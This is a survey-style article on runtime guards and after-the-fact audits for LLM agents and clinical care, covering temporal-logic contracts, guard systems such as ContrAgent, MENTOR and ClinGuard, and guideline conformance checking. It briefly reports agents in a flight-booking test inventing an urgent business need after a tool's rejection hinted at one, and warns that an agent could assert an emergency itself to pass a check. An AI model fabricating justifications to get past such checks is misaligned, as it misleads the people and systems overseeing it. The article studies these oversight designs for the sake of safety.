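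Guards can still pressure an agent to act. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a guard called ContrAgent, which grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep, both written as formulas in finite-trace LTL. For example, a hospital might assume that the laboratory feed is working and require a kidney test before contrast. If the feed fails, ContrAgent's report attributes the problem to the surroundings rather than the agent.

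How ContrAgent handles a duty depends on how the contract states it. For G(trigger → X response), it tells the agent to make the required call next and refuses everything else. If this form were used for the antibiotic in septic shock, it would delay fluids, oxygen and blood cultures until the agent ordered the drug. For G(trigger → F response), ContrAgent waits until the end of the session, reminds the agent of anything still missing and records a failure if the agent does not respond.

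MENTOR tracks open duties, those the agent has yet to fulfill, throughout the task. Before use, a language model translates the procedure manual into LTL and constraints on the arguments of calls. Software then models the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and its environment determines the results. For each point in the game, the software identifies which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring an open duty closer to completion. During the task, MENTOR blocks the first kind and suggests the second. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while a duty is open.

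With open-weight models, MENTOR can also raise the probability of the tokens that lead to a suggested call. It adds ηb to each of these tokens' probabilities, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Anand and colleagues set η to 0.5, and b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent delays the call. If MENTOR changes no other token, a token with a probability of 5% rises to about 37% (0.55/1.5) when b is 1, and to about 53% when b is 2. This makes the call more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In medicine, it could also push a model towards a drug that the model was right to withhold, for example because of an allergy mentioned only in a note.

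Both systems were tested on the healthcare part of the same benchmark, which covers customer service, not treatment. Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task. With MENTOR's written advice, this figure rose from 0% to 85% for the small model Llama 3.1 and from 87% to 92% for the stronger Qwen3.6. The gain for Qwen3.6 is within the margin of error.

Xiao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored permitted and forbidden requests separately. With ContrAgent, the agent correctly blocked 100% of forbidden healthcare requests, up from 48%. Completion of permitted requests fell from 90% to 83%, because the agent sometimes did not try again after a refusal. With a language model as judge, completion fell to 20%.

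Guards can protect a future duty by refusing an action that would make the duty impossible to fulfill. In the earlier stroke example, the patient must get thrombolysis and must not get it after heparin. Agent-C's solver considers all the rules together, so it should refuse heparin if the patient has not yet had thrombolysis. MENTOR's game should give the same result. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it would probably allow the heparin and then have to refuse the thrombolysis.

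None of these three languages has an operator for a deadline in minutes. MENTOR counts calls instead, and in one set of tests it let the task end after 25 calls even if a duty was still open. For the antibiotic rule, a hospital would still need the monitor's timer and a nurse to page. The guard could refuse a discharge or transfer order while the antibiotic is due, unless the order passes that duty to someone else.

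### How many rules need temporal logic

Hong and colleagues give some reason to doubt that guards often need temporal logic. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of tool-using agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks had requirements that anyone could verify, and information was lacking for the remaining five.

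They then took three sets of requirements and asked which requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They considered six methods: checking a call's arguments against stored data, restricting the call's format, asking the user to confirm, using fixed response templates, temporal logic, and information-flow control, which tracks where data may go.

| Benchmark | Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Need temporal logic or information-flow control |
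|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) | 0 |
| CAR-bench | in-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) | 0 |
| MedAgentBench | medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) | 5 |
| All three | | 126 | 93 (74%) | 5 |

The simple methods were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). All five exceptions came from MedAgentBench, the medical set, where they made up 15% of the enforceable requirements. MedAgentBench also had the lowest share of requirements that code could enforce.

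Language models, not clinicians, wrote the medical requirements. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis using GPT-5 produced another 5,138 candidates, which sampling and merging reduced to 38. They set aside 31 of the combined 88 as out of scope, some because the available tools made them impossible. They also left ten of the 34 enforceable rules out of their experiment because writing the checks required medical knowledge they did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

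In 23% of 300 medical tasks, GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 rules tested, even though its instructions contained the full policy. It broke at least one rule in 62% of 50 tasks where a user tried to provoke a violation. The checks built by Hong and colleagues blocked every call that would have broken one of these rules, and the success rate on the ordinary tasks rose from 59% to 67%. Based on the logs, they suggest that the error messages helped the agent find a permitted way to finish.

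Simple checks are enough for many rules that look back in time. For example, an ordering tool can query a database for a patient's creatinine results from the last 48 hours without any temporal logic software. A temporal logic formula is still useful as the reviewed statement of what the query should do, and a monitor can use it too.

The 5% figure is a poor guide to clinical guidelines, however. Two of the three rule sets are not medical, and the third came from a list of tools rather than a guideline. MedAgentBench tasks are requests such as looking up a record or ordering a drug, which rarely need rules about what must happen over the next six hours. Hong and colleagues also class "procedure-following" requirements, such as asking for the traveller's details before the trip details, as unenforceable. Temporal logic can easily express that order. The difficulty is probably that the steps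 take place in conversation, which a guard on tool calls cannot observe.

Deadlines for future actions are the clearest case for temporal logic, because no precondition can express them. They probably make up well over 5% of the recommendations in a real guideline, but confirming this would require counting them.

### When refusing is harmful

Refusing a doubtful action is usually the safe choice for an airline agent. On a ward, it is also a decision about treatment. A patient with a suspected tear in the aorta may need a contrast scan within minutes, and the kidney test may take an hour. The rule therefore needs an exception:

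G(contrast → (O[0,48h] creatinine ∨ emergency)).

The agent should not be able to make the "emergency" proposition true by itself. In the flight-booking test, the booking tool's rejection message mentioned that an urgent business need would justify business class, and unguarded agents often then invented one. The proposition should come from a clinician's entry in the record, and the guard should ignore any reason the agent gives in the order.

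A guard also needs a safe fallback, which depends on the action. If it blocks a new drug, the patient stays on the current treatment while someone reviews the order. If a dosing policy selects a vasopressor rate above the permitted maximum, the guard could keep the current rate, lower the selected rate to the maximum or stop the pump. Stopping the pump could make the patient's blood pressure collapse, and keeping the current rate is also risky if the next decision is four hours away. The specification should define a fallback for each type of action and how long it may last before a clinician has to decide.

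Clinicians need a way to override the guard, and the agent must not have access to it. The system should record who made each override and why. Frequent overrides of one rule may mean that the rule is wrong, that its data are unreliable, or that staff have started to dismiss its warnings out of habit. Someone has to review the cases to find out which, because the count alone is not enough to tell.

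Sometimes two rules leave no permitted action. ContrAgent tests in advance whether all its contracts can hold together and reports the smallest sets that cannot. But some conflicts depend on how events unfold. Suppose a hospital requires a contrast scan within 30 minutes of a suspected stroke and a kidney test before any contrast. Both rules can hold if the laboratory returns the result quickly, so the advance check finds no conflict. If there is still no result at minute 29, giving the contrast breaks one rule and waiting breaks the other.

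A guard that can only refuse actions would always resolve this conflict in favour of waiting, because it can block the scan but cannot make it happen sooner. The hospital has to decide which rule takes priority, or have the guard escalate to a clinician while there is still time to choose, for example at minute 15. The same problem arises on a larger scale when whole guidelines conflict.

### ClinGuard

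The most detailed clinical design so far is for paperwork and handovers, where a delay is less dangerous. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, use the example of moving a patient from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. The agent drafts each step but has no power to carry it out. ClinGuard checks the draft against a frozen copy of the patient's data and a numbered version of the rules. Five checks run in order and stop at the first failure:

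1. access rights and privacy
2. a source for every claim
3. prerequisites and prohibitions
4. completeness and consistency
5. risk level and the human sign-off it requires

ClinGuard's verdict on an action is approve, revise, veto or escalate. For example, if the agent tries to send a referral without a required screening form, ClinGuard returns an instruction to obtain the form first.

ClinGuard passes duties to people. If a facility does not acknowledge a referral within four hours of its being sent, the case goes to a case manager. In MTL this would be G(referral_sent → F[0,4h](acknowledged ∨ escalated)), although ClinGuard uses a list of states and timers instead of temporal logic. If ClinGuard cannot verify the version of the rules or write to its log, it authorises nothing. This default is reasonable for a referral but would be a poor choice for a vasopressor pump.

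Much of the design exists only on paper.

| Part of ClinGuard | Status |
|---|---|
| The five checks, the verdicts and the decision log | built and run on past or synthetic patient records |
| Rules for nursing-facility placement | built and run on the same kinds of records |
| Automatic cuts in the agent's authority when problems build up | built, but not yet triggered in live use |
| Adjusting thresholds when staff override too often | procedure specified, no hospital data yet |
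| Writing to a commercial health record | specified only |
| Five other workflows, such as specialist referrals | specified only |
| Effects on patients and staff | not evaluated, trial planned |

Wu and colleagues tested the checks by planting faults in the agent's proposals, such as an invented policy number or an unfinished task reported as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the right check fired on the altered proposal and not on the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on real, de-identified records. Most misses involved missing prerequisites, where the original already lacked the screening form and the check fired on both versions. The researchers derived the faults from ClinGuard's rules, so the test shows that the checks work as written, but not how many naturally occurring errors they would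 catch.

In a separate load test, ClinGuard's checks took a median of about 0.1 seconds per transaction, while the whole process took roughly 25 seconds. ClinGuard approved none of the 674 transactions, partly because forms and insurance records were missing from the test data. As a result, nobody has yet seen it approve an action and carry it through, and the test cannot show how often ClinGuard would hold up a referral that was in order.

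Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke Health in which hospital units switch from usual care to ClinGuard in random order. In each unit, ClinGuard will first record its verdicts without acting on them, and then staff will have to approve every action that affects anyone outside the unit. The main outcomes are time to placement and the amount of work staff have to redo.

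## Auditing completed care against a guideline

An audit comes too late to help the patient, but the auditor has the whole trace and can evaluate rules that a monitor had to leave undecided. The auditor can also wait for late entries and ask staff why they left out a step. Conformance checking usually has four steps: building a trace from the records, checking each rule, sorting the deviations by type, and having a clinician judge them.

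### Deviations that come from the record

To build a trace, the auditor has to merge entries from several hospital systems, put them in order and match them to the rules' propositions. Mistakes at this stage can look like mistakes in care. *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026) describes a check of COVID-19 care against Declare rules. The core clinical rules, such as triage before discharge from the emergency department, held in every trace. Most deviations involved patients with no emergency visit on record or entries in an impossible order, such as monitoring recorded a few minutes before the patient's estimated arrival.

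The researchers corrected the timestamps before further analysis. This is reasonable for a study of patient flow but risky in an audit, because moving entries to their expected positions can hide care that really happened in the wrong order. It is safer to keep the original timestamps and report "cannot tell" for any verdict that depends on a doubtful one.

### The smallest correction

A yes/no check shows only whether a trace satisfies a rule. An alignment is the smallest set of changes that would make the trace conform. *Timed Trace Alignment with Metric Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Murano and colleagues, 2021) defines alignments for MTL, counting each inserted or deleted event as one change.

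In their example, the rule G(a → F[0,1] b) requires b within one time unit of a, but a happens at 1.5 and b at 2.51. Deleting a or inserting an extra b soon after it would fix the violation, each with a penalty of 1. If septic shock began at 10:00 and the antibiotic was given at 11:01, the alignment would either delete the shock or add a second antibiotic. A clinician would say that the dose was a minute late. Moving the dose takes one deletion and one insertion, so it has a penalty of 2 and is never the best alignment. An auditor can avoid such results by setting a very high penalty for deleting a diagnosis and adding a "move" operation with a low penalty.

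Alignments are more useful than yes/no audits when one gap breaks several rules. If three drugs each require an earlier allergy check and the check is missing, a yes/no audit reports three violations, whereas an alignment inserts the one missing check.

De Giacomo and colleagues proved that a best alignment can be computed for any MTL formula that some trace satisfies, though their method needs a lot of computation. *Aligning Metric Temporal Constraints and Event Logs via Numeric Planning* (Acitelli, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) recasts the problem for timed Declare rules so that planning software can solve it, and reports that this approach scales.

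### The guideline as the model

*Using model checking for critiquing based on clinical guidelines* (Groot, Hommersom and colleagues, 2009) treats the guideline as the model and the patient's treatment as the formula. It uses the 2002 Dutch breast cancer guideline, which the follow-up to the Protocure project had translated for the SMV model checker. Every path through the model is a course of treatment that the guideline allows, so a patient's treatment conforms if at least one path contains it.

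Two CTL formulas do most of the work. P stands for the patient's findings and a for an action:

- AX(P → AG ¬a) means that the action conflicts with the findings, because no path for such a patient includes it.
- AX(P → AF a) means that the findings support the action, because every path for such a patient includes it.

The formulas start with AX because the model sets the patient's findings in its second state. If neither formula holds, the guideline leaves the action optional. If a supported action is missing from the record, the audit reports a missing mandatory step.

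Groot and colleagues sort deviations into eight types. For the T types, they assume that the treatment is wrong, and for the F types, they assume that it is right and look for the fault in the findings.

| | T: fault in the treatment | F: fault in the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a finding needed to justify the action is missing | the action is right, but the record lacks the finding that supports it |
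| 2 | the action conflicts with the findings | a finding is wrong for the action |
| 3 | the actions are in the wrong order | the findings do not fit the order |
| 4 | a mandatory action is missing | the record includes findings that the guideline does not use |

In each of the first three rows, both types describe the same mismatch. Suppose a patient gets hormonal therapy, which the guideline reserves for tumours with hormone receptors, but her record lists the tumour as having none. Either the treatment or the receptor entry is wrong, and someone has to check the pathology report to find out which.

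### The breast-cancer cases

One patient had ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Her doctors first performed a sentinel node procedure (SN), which tests the lymph nodes that cancer would reach first, and then gave breast-conserving therapy (BCT). The formula for this treatment is

EF(DCIS ∧ EX EF(SN ∧ EX EF BCT)).

The formula was false, so the guideline model has no path on which a patient with DCIS has the sentinel node procedure (SN) and later breast-conserving therapy (BCT). A model checker cannot show this with a counterexample, because the formula fails only if every path lacks the sequence. Groot and colleagues therefore weakened the formula step by step. It was true when they kept either action alone, so the problem was the combination or its order. Checking the formula with SN and BCT swapped would show which.

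They examined seven typical cases from a Dutch cancer registry, covering patients treated between January 2003 and June 2004, and all seven deviated from the guideline. In three of them, the guideline's 2004 revision explained some of the differences, so the doctors may have been acting on evidence that was not yet in the guideline. Other deviations may have come from the data, because the registry's terms differed so much from the guideline's that medical experts had to translate between them by hand. Seven cases picked as typical cannot show how often doctors depart from the guideline.

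Another case was an Australian woman with invasive cancer, who had a sentinel node procedure, a mastectomy and an axillary clearance (removal of the lymph nodes in the armpit). Groot and colleagues dropped the order of the actions from the check, then one action at a time, and found that no path through the guideline for her combined the node procedure with the clearance. This result gives little basis for judging her doctors, who had no reason to follow a Dutch guideline. It may also partly reflect a simplification in the method, which fixes all findings before treatment starts, whereas a sentinel node procedure is done to produce a new finding that helps decide the next step.

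Searching the whole model for every patient is slow, so Groot and colleagues also worked out in advance which combinations of findings allow each action. In their example, two combinations allowed hormonal therapy, both with receptors present. Auditing a new record then requires only a look-up in the resulting table, but the table does not cover the order of actions, and this version of the method cannot detect missing mandatory actions.

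### Separate rules for melanoma

A model of a whole guideline has to anticipate every acceptable course of treatment. A research group tried this for melanoma, a skin cancer, but found it almost impossible and switched to separate rules. *Declarative Guideline Conformance Checking of Clinical Treatments* (Grüger, Geyer et al., 2022) uses Arden Syntax for these rules, a standard language for medical rules that hospital software can run. Its operators include "before", "after" and "n days after", so it can express many of the same deadlines as MTL.

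One study drew 39 statements at random from two chapters of the German melanoma guideline. Five were optional and nine needed data that the records lacked, which left 25 to turn into rules. Doctors and computer scientists wrote these rules together in workshops and tested them on invented patient cases that did or did not comply with the guideline.

Of 47 rule checks on the records of five real patients, 21 failed. Each patient's score was the share of applicable rules that the trace satisfied. Scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.66, with a mean of 0.478. Grüger and colleagues note that the score ignores severity, so a slightly late follow-up visit would count as much as a missing operation.

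They also wrote the corrections for each rule by hand, because automatic alignments had proposed changes that make no medical sense, such as deleting a patient's disease. The 21 corrections were 15 deletions and six insertions, which suggests that most failures were steps the rules did not allow rather than missing steps. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the records often don't show why a step was taken. For example, a scan for another illness can look like an unnecessary melanoma scan.

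### Stroke care, audited from discharge letters

In *LLM-Orchestrated Conformance Checking in Stroke Care Without Computer-Interpretable Guidelines*, Leonardi, Montani and colleagues (2026) used language models for nearly every step of an audit at Alessandria Hospital in Italy. The rules were Python scripts, not temporal logic, but many included deadlines or required a certain order.

| Step | Result | Check |
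|---|---|---|
| Extract traces from discharge letters | 463 traces, with 47 activities on average | physicians reviewed a random 20% and judged all of them correct |
| Extract rules from the Italian stroke guideline | 161 rules | physicians found three incomplete and thin coverage of one diagnosis; a revised prompt fixed this |
| Keep the rules that the letters can test | 50 rules | language model only |
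| Turn the rules into scripts | 50 scripts | a second language model corrected the code |

The physicians found no errors in about 93 traces, which is encouraging but compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. They compared the traces with the discharge letters rather than with what happened on the ward. The treating team writes these letters as summaries at the end of the stay, and they can leave out routine drugs and exact times.

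The main result is conformance above 86%, but the abstract gives this as a share of traces and the results section as a share of rules. The two shares can be very different. If every patient broke exactly one of 50 rules, no trace would fully conform, yet each rule could still hold for 98% of patients.

The results for individual rules are more useful. Under one rule, patients with a brain haemorrhage should start treatment for high blood pressure and have any blood thinners reversed as soon as they reach the emergency department. This rule held for 62% of the patients it applied to. In most of the other cases, treatment started only on the neurology ward, which suggested poor communication between the two departments. In one case, staff first treated the patient for an accident at home and recognised only later that a stroke had caused it.

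The published code also contains an error that the physicians and the second model both seem to have missed. The script for mechanical thrombectomy (removing a clot through a catheter) checks that the procedure took place within six hours of the first symptoms. If the trace has no onset time, the script uses the time of the first event instead. Suppose a patient's symptoms began at 08:00, the first recorded event was arrival at 13:00, and the thrombectomy took place at 15:00. The true delay is seven hours, but the script calculates two and reports that the care conformed, when it should report "cannot tell".

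An earlier version of the method, described in *Checking Medical Process Conformance by Exploiting LLMs* (Leonardi, Montani and Striani, 2025), had a different limitation. It checked that patients received thrombolysis within 4.5 hours of onset, but counted only traces that included thrombolysis, so it missed eligible patients who never got the drug. The precedence rule that Xu and colleagues used for stroke has the same limitation. The thrombectomy script avoids it by reporting a violation if an eligible patient had no thrombectomy.

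### Letting a language model judge the record

An auditor could skip the rules and give a language model the guideline and the record. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* (Schubert, Soyka and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this. The model identifies the diagnosis in a medical report and suggests a guideline. A clinician makes the final choice, and ordinary software retrieves the guideline's text. The model turns the text into a checklist if it isn't one already, then judges the report against each item. A clinician verifies the result.

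With GPT-4, MedCheckLLM correctly judged 67 of 77 checklist items (87%) on simulated headache reports and 24 of 31 (77%) on four reports written by physicians. It suggested an existing guideline for only 12 of 17 headache reports, so a clinician chooses the guideline. The samples are small, and newer models would probably do better.

The approach is easy to set up, and updating it for a new edition of a guideline requires only the new text. But the headache checklists consisted of diagnostic criteria, such as whether the reported symptoms match the stated diagnosis. The test therefore shows little about whether a model can judge if care followed the required order and met deadlines over a long stay.

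Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, studied that question outside medicine. They found that language models judged temporal rules less accurately as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules and of different propositions grew. In their alternative, a language model labels which propositions are true in each part of the log, and software then evaluates an LTL formula on the labels by progression, the rewriting method used for monitors. Even small models used this way matched or beat the strongest models acting as judges.

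A hospital could divide the work of an audit in the same way. A language model could decide whether a free-text note records a suspicion of sepsis, and software could count the minutes until the antibiotic was given. If the verdict is wrong, a clinician can see whether the error came from the model's label or the formula.

### When the audited party is an agent

None of these clinical studies audited an agent. An agent's log of tool calls can be much more complete than a discharge letter, which matters because an agent can reach a good answer through a bad process. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) shows two runs of a programming assistant that end in the same answer, so a check of the answer alone would pass both. In one, the agent searched the files and read the relevant one. In the other, it made no retrieval calls and answered from what the model had learned in training.

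AgentLTL checks finished traces against rules written in a version of first-order LTL. One rule requires every name and number in the final answer to appear in the result of a tool call. In a hospital, a similar rule could detect a potassium value that the agent invented, but not a real value that it attributed to the wrong day.

The system also gives each rule a weight, and the score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. Suppose an allergy check has weight 10 and nine minor rules have weight 1 each. Missing only the allergy check gives a score of 1 − 10/19, or about 0.47, while breaking only one minor rule gives about 0.95. Without weights, both scores would be 0.9. Weighting addresses the problem with severity in the melanoma study, but clinicians would have to choose the weights.

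An auditor can also rerun an agent on the same case to see whether a lapse was typical. If a physician misses a deadline, the auditor has only one trace and cannot tell. Elkoussy and Perez ran each of seven models 360 times per setting, on 12 artificial procedures at five levels of difficulty. All seven did worst on the overall order of tool calls. The tools only did arithmetic, so the scores do not apply to medicine, but a hospital could use the same design. If an agent deviated in 3 of 60 reruns of a case, its estimated deviation rate for that case would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%.

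An auditor can also rerun a case with one fact changed. If the auditor suspects that an agent withheld an antibiotic because of an old allergy note, they can test this directly by removing the note and rerunning the case.

Reruns also have limits. The hospital has to restore the record as it stood at the time, or the agent will see results that arrived later. If the agent orders a lactate test that nobody ordered in the original case, a simulator has to generate the result. The vendor may also have replaced the model since then, so the hospital would be testing a different agent.

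Stored logs also let a hospital check old cases against a new rule, for example after an incident. If the rule is a temporal formula over structured events, this takes little more than running the formula on the old logs. Rules about free text take more computation, because a language model has to reread each log. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes that a model summarize each log once, so that all later checks can use the short summary. In a test with eight rules, this method used about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the logs, and was at least as accurate when the same small model did the checking. The hospital should still keep the full logs, because a summary can omit a detail that matters only to a rule written later.

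### Justified deviations and harmful conformity

More data and repeated runs do not settle whether a deviation was wrong. In the Alessandria study, the lowest conformance that Leonardi and colleagues discuss was 6% of applicable traces, for a rule on fever after an ischaemic stroke. The rule calls for drug treatment, preferably paracetamol, to keep the temperature below 37°C. Of the traces that did not conform, 69% involved bacterial infections treated with antibiotics and 6% involved COVID-19. Most of the others were brief fevers that passed without treatment, or fevers that began just before the patient left the ward. The researchers concluded that most of these deviations were correct adaptations to the patient.

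That conclusion may be too generous. An antibiotic treats the infection, but it can take days to bring the temperature down, and a patient can have paracetamol in the meantime. Some patients may also have received paracetamol without anyone mentioning it in the discharge letter. The 6% could reflect good judgement, a lapse or poor documentation, and a clinician would need the medication records to tell these apart.

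Care can satisfy the same rule and still be harmful, as when a patient with pneumonia gets paracetamol promptly but nobody looks for the infection. An agent that always ordered paracetamol for fever and did nothing else would score far better on this rule than the Alessandria physicians, but some of its patients would die of untreated infections. An audit that sends only violations to clinicians would miss those cases. Clinicians should also review a random sample of conforming traces, preferably without knowing the verdict.

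## Ambiguous, incomplete and conflicting guidelines

Clinicians can dispute a verdict even when the record is complete and the formula has no mistakes, because the guideline may allow several readings and whoever wrote the formula had to choose one. A patient with two diseases may also fall under two guidelines that cannot both be followed.

### Where a guideline leaves a choice

*Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness* (Yu, Pacheco and colleagues, 2022) calls a statement ambiguous if it has several legitimate readings, and a term vague if its boundaries are fuzzy. For example, "patients aged 40 or over" is ambiguous when nobody specifies the date on which the patient must be 40, and "young" is vague. Anyone writing a formula faces both problems, along with several others.

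| Difficulty | Example | What the author has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vague term | "promptly", "unstable" | a number or a specific finding |
| Undefined time zero | "within one hour" | the event that starts the clock |
| Word of graded force | "should", "consider" | what follows a breach |
| Unstated exception | a recommended drug, with no mention of allergy | the condition that cancels the rule |
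| Missing case | advice for high and low results but not for those in between | a new rule, or the verdict "not covered" |
| Clinical judgement | "if clinically appropriate" | who judges, and where they record it |

Codish and Shiffman (2005), in *A Model of Ambiguity and Vagueness in Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*, link unclear wording to inconsistent interpretation and medical errors, and consider resolving it essential to putting a guideline into software. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67%. Some of that gap may arise because simple actions are easier both to describe clearly and to carry out.

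Written definitions for finding patients with a given condition in hospital records raise many of the same problems as guidelines. Yu and colleagues counted the questions that programmers asked while implementing such definitions. Programmers asked about a missing reference time in 58% of definitions and about an undefined word such as "chronic" in 5%. The 5% figure is probably too low, because people can settle on a meaning for a vague word without noticing. A language model that translates a guideline could also choose one meaning without flagging the ambiguity.

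Guideline panels sometimes use vague wording deliberately because the evidence supports nothing more exact. Gupta and Kastner (2021), in *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, advise panels to acknowledge this and give the reason. In their example, "infrequent" glucose testing becomes "once- or twice-weekly", with a note that the panel chose the frequency by consensus. This gives the rule author a number and a good reason not to treat a third weekly test as a serious breach.

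### When several people encode the same guideline

Lacson, Eskian and colleagues (2022), in *Representing narrative evidence as clinical evidence logic statements*, asked four doctors and a medical student to rewrite guidelines on medical imaging as if–then rules. They compared the results with versions that experts had written for a public library. Before training, 20 of 261 rules (8%) matched the expert version completely. After two two-hour training sessions, 63 did (24%). The participants encoded the same rules both times, so practice may explain some of the gain.

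The results also varied widely between guidelines. Matches rose from 0 to 12 of 14 for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) but stayed at 0 of 17 for cardiac imaging. Participants did better when the source was a flowchart or table (26%) than when it was prose (11%), which suggests that panels could prevent some errors by publishing their recommendations as flowcharts or tables.

A complete match is a strict test. When two clinicians reviewed 40 of the rules, they judged only eight similar to the expert version but 18 faithful to the guideline's intent. One of the faithful rules, on scans for neck pain, had an extra condition requiring an insurance claim for physiotherapy or a chiropractic evaluation in the previous 60 days. The reviewers felt this did not change the intent, but software would refuse the scan to a patient who had paid for physiotherapy privately. Clinicians may therefore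 consider two encodings equivalent even when they give different verdicts on real patients.

### One patient, three starting times

Whether treatment meets the one-hour rule for antibiotics can depend on which event starts the hour. Suppose a patient arrives at triage at 10:00 and has low blood pressure at 10:40. A physician documents sepsis at 11:10, and the patient receives the antibiotic at 11:50.

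| Event that starts the clock | Time | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 10:00 | 110 minutes | violated |
| Low blood pressure | 10:40 | 70 minutes | violated |
| Sepsis documented | 11:10 | 40 minutes | satisfied |

The earlier formula measures time from when suspected sepsis and shock are first both true. In this case, that is 11:10 if the blood pressure is still low, so the care would count as on time.

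All three starting points have been used. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2018 treatment bundle counted from triage for emergency patients. *Impact of a Mental Health Diagnosis on Emergency Department Adherence* counts from the earliest sign of organ dysfunction, such as low blood pressure. The Japanese study *Hour-1 bundle adherence was associated with reduction of in-hospital mortality* counts from the recognition of sepsis. SEP-1, the US government's quality measure for sepsis care, instead counts from when the patient meets the last of several criteria, as *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* explains.

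If the rule also accepts earlier treatment, a dose given by 11:00 meets it under all three readings, and a dose given after 12:10 fails under all three. The result depends on the reading only during the 70 minutes in between, which is the gap between the earliest and latest starting times. A longer deadline would move this period without shortening it. With a three-hour limit, it would run from 13:00 to 14:10, and this patient's dose would be on time under every reading.

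Choosing one definition does not remove the problem, because people can apply it differently. In *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018), an official hospital reviewer and two clinicians applied the SEP-1 definition to each of 80 cases at three US hospitals. All three reviewers agreed on time zero to within a minute in only 29 cases (36%). In the other 51, the median difference between the clinicians and the official reviewer was 40 minutes.

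The official reviewers passed 19 of the 80 cases (24%), while the strictest clinician at each hospital passed fewer, for a combined total of nine (11%). Reviewers had to find the first note of a suspected infection, sometimes among dozens of notes with copied text, and decide whether organ dysfunction was new. They agreed least often when sepsis began after admission (four of 25 cases). The clinicians had only an hour's training, so experienced reviewers might agree more often. But *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* found poor agreement even among intensive-care specialists about whether a patient had sepsis.

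### Handling an unclear term

The simplest approach is to fix one reading and record who chose it. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* describes a team encoding a US opioid guideline that left "long-acting agents" and "continuous, chronic pain" undefined. The person encoding it agreed on definitions with the medical director and a clinical nurse specialist of a pain clinic, then recorded them in plain but exact English in a "Rules Document". For sepsis, such a document could name the event that starts the clock, the alternatives and the committee that decided. However, two hospitals that provide identical care can then report different compliance rates. A hospital could also choose the reading that makes its compliance look better, such as counting from documentation.

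A checker can instead evaluate every plausible reading and report a verdict only when they all agree. For the 11:50 dose, it would report "depends on the reading" and list the three results. This makes the ambiguity visible but leaves more cases without a verdict. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten terms with three readings each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, although most of them will make no difference to a particular patient. Someone also has to decide which readings are plausible, because one far-fetched reading could leave nearly every case undecided. The approach suits an audit better than a guard, which has to act on each order as it arrives.

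Graded deadlines replace the yes/no verdict with a score. The score might be 1 for any dose within 60 minutes, then fall linearly to 0 at 120 minutes. This fits "ideally within 1 hr" better than a sharp cut-off does. But the three readings would still give the patient scores of 0.17, 0.83 and 1, because a graded deadline doesn't settle when the hour starts. The slope is also hard to justify from evidence, and an alert needs a threshold, which reintroduces a sharp cut-off.

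For a term such as "unstable", the author can leave the decision to a clinician, whose entry in the record makes the proposition true or false. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* defines a term as clear if nearly all prescribers would agree on whether it applies to a given patient, which is a useful test for choosing the terms to leave to a clinician. The study separately assesses whether a machine could code the term. If prescribers find a term clear but software cannot code it, better data are needed. An unclear term, such as "a significant risk factor for major bleeding", needs someone's judgement.

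Asking clinicians takes time, and two of them may answer differently. A monitor also cannot reach a verdict until someone answers. The answer should be recorded before the patient's outcome is known, because hindsight could change the answer.

### Strong and weak recommendations

Some wording signals how binding a recommendation is. NICE's *Writing recommendations* tells authors to use "offer" when the evidence is strong and "consider" when it is less certain. Other panels are less consistent. *Wording of American Urological Association Guideline Recommendations* found "should" in 74% of 754 recommendations, so the verb was a poor guide to strength. About 350 of the recommendations had no strength grade because the panels had issued them as expert opinion or clinical principles. A rule author should therefore use the panel's grade if there is one, and otherwise ask the panel or local clinicians.

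Readers respond very differently to strong and weak recommendations. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, surveyed 1,620 physicians and medical students in German-speaking countries. Given a strong recommendation in favour of a treatment, 87% would treat all eligible patients. Given a weak one, 9% would treat all of them, 47% would treat selected patients and 44% would only consider treatment. On average, respondents said they would treat 46 of 100 eligible patients on a weak recommendation, with a standard deviation of 25. A compliance rate of 50% on a weak recommendation therefore does not indicate poor care.

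Guideline Central's *IDSA GUIDELINES Bundle* lists adherence to a strong recommendation as a possible measure of quality. A specification can reflect the difference in strength by treating a breach of a strong recommendation as a violation and using a weak one only to prompt a decision. "Consider the drug" could become

G(eligible → F[0,24h](given ∨ reason_recorded)).

A clinician who considers the drug and decides against it satisfies this rule. "Offer" needs another proposition, because a patient can decline. The rule should test whether someone offered the treatment, not whether the patient received it.

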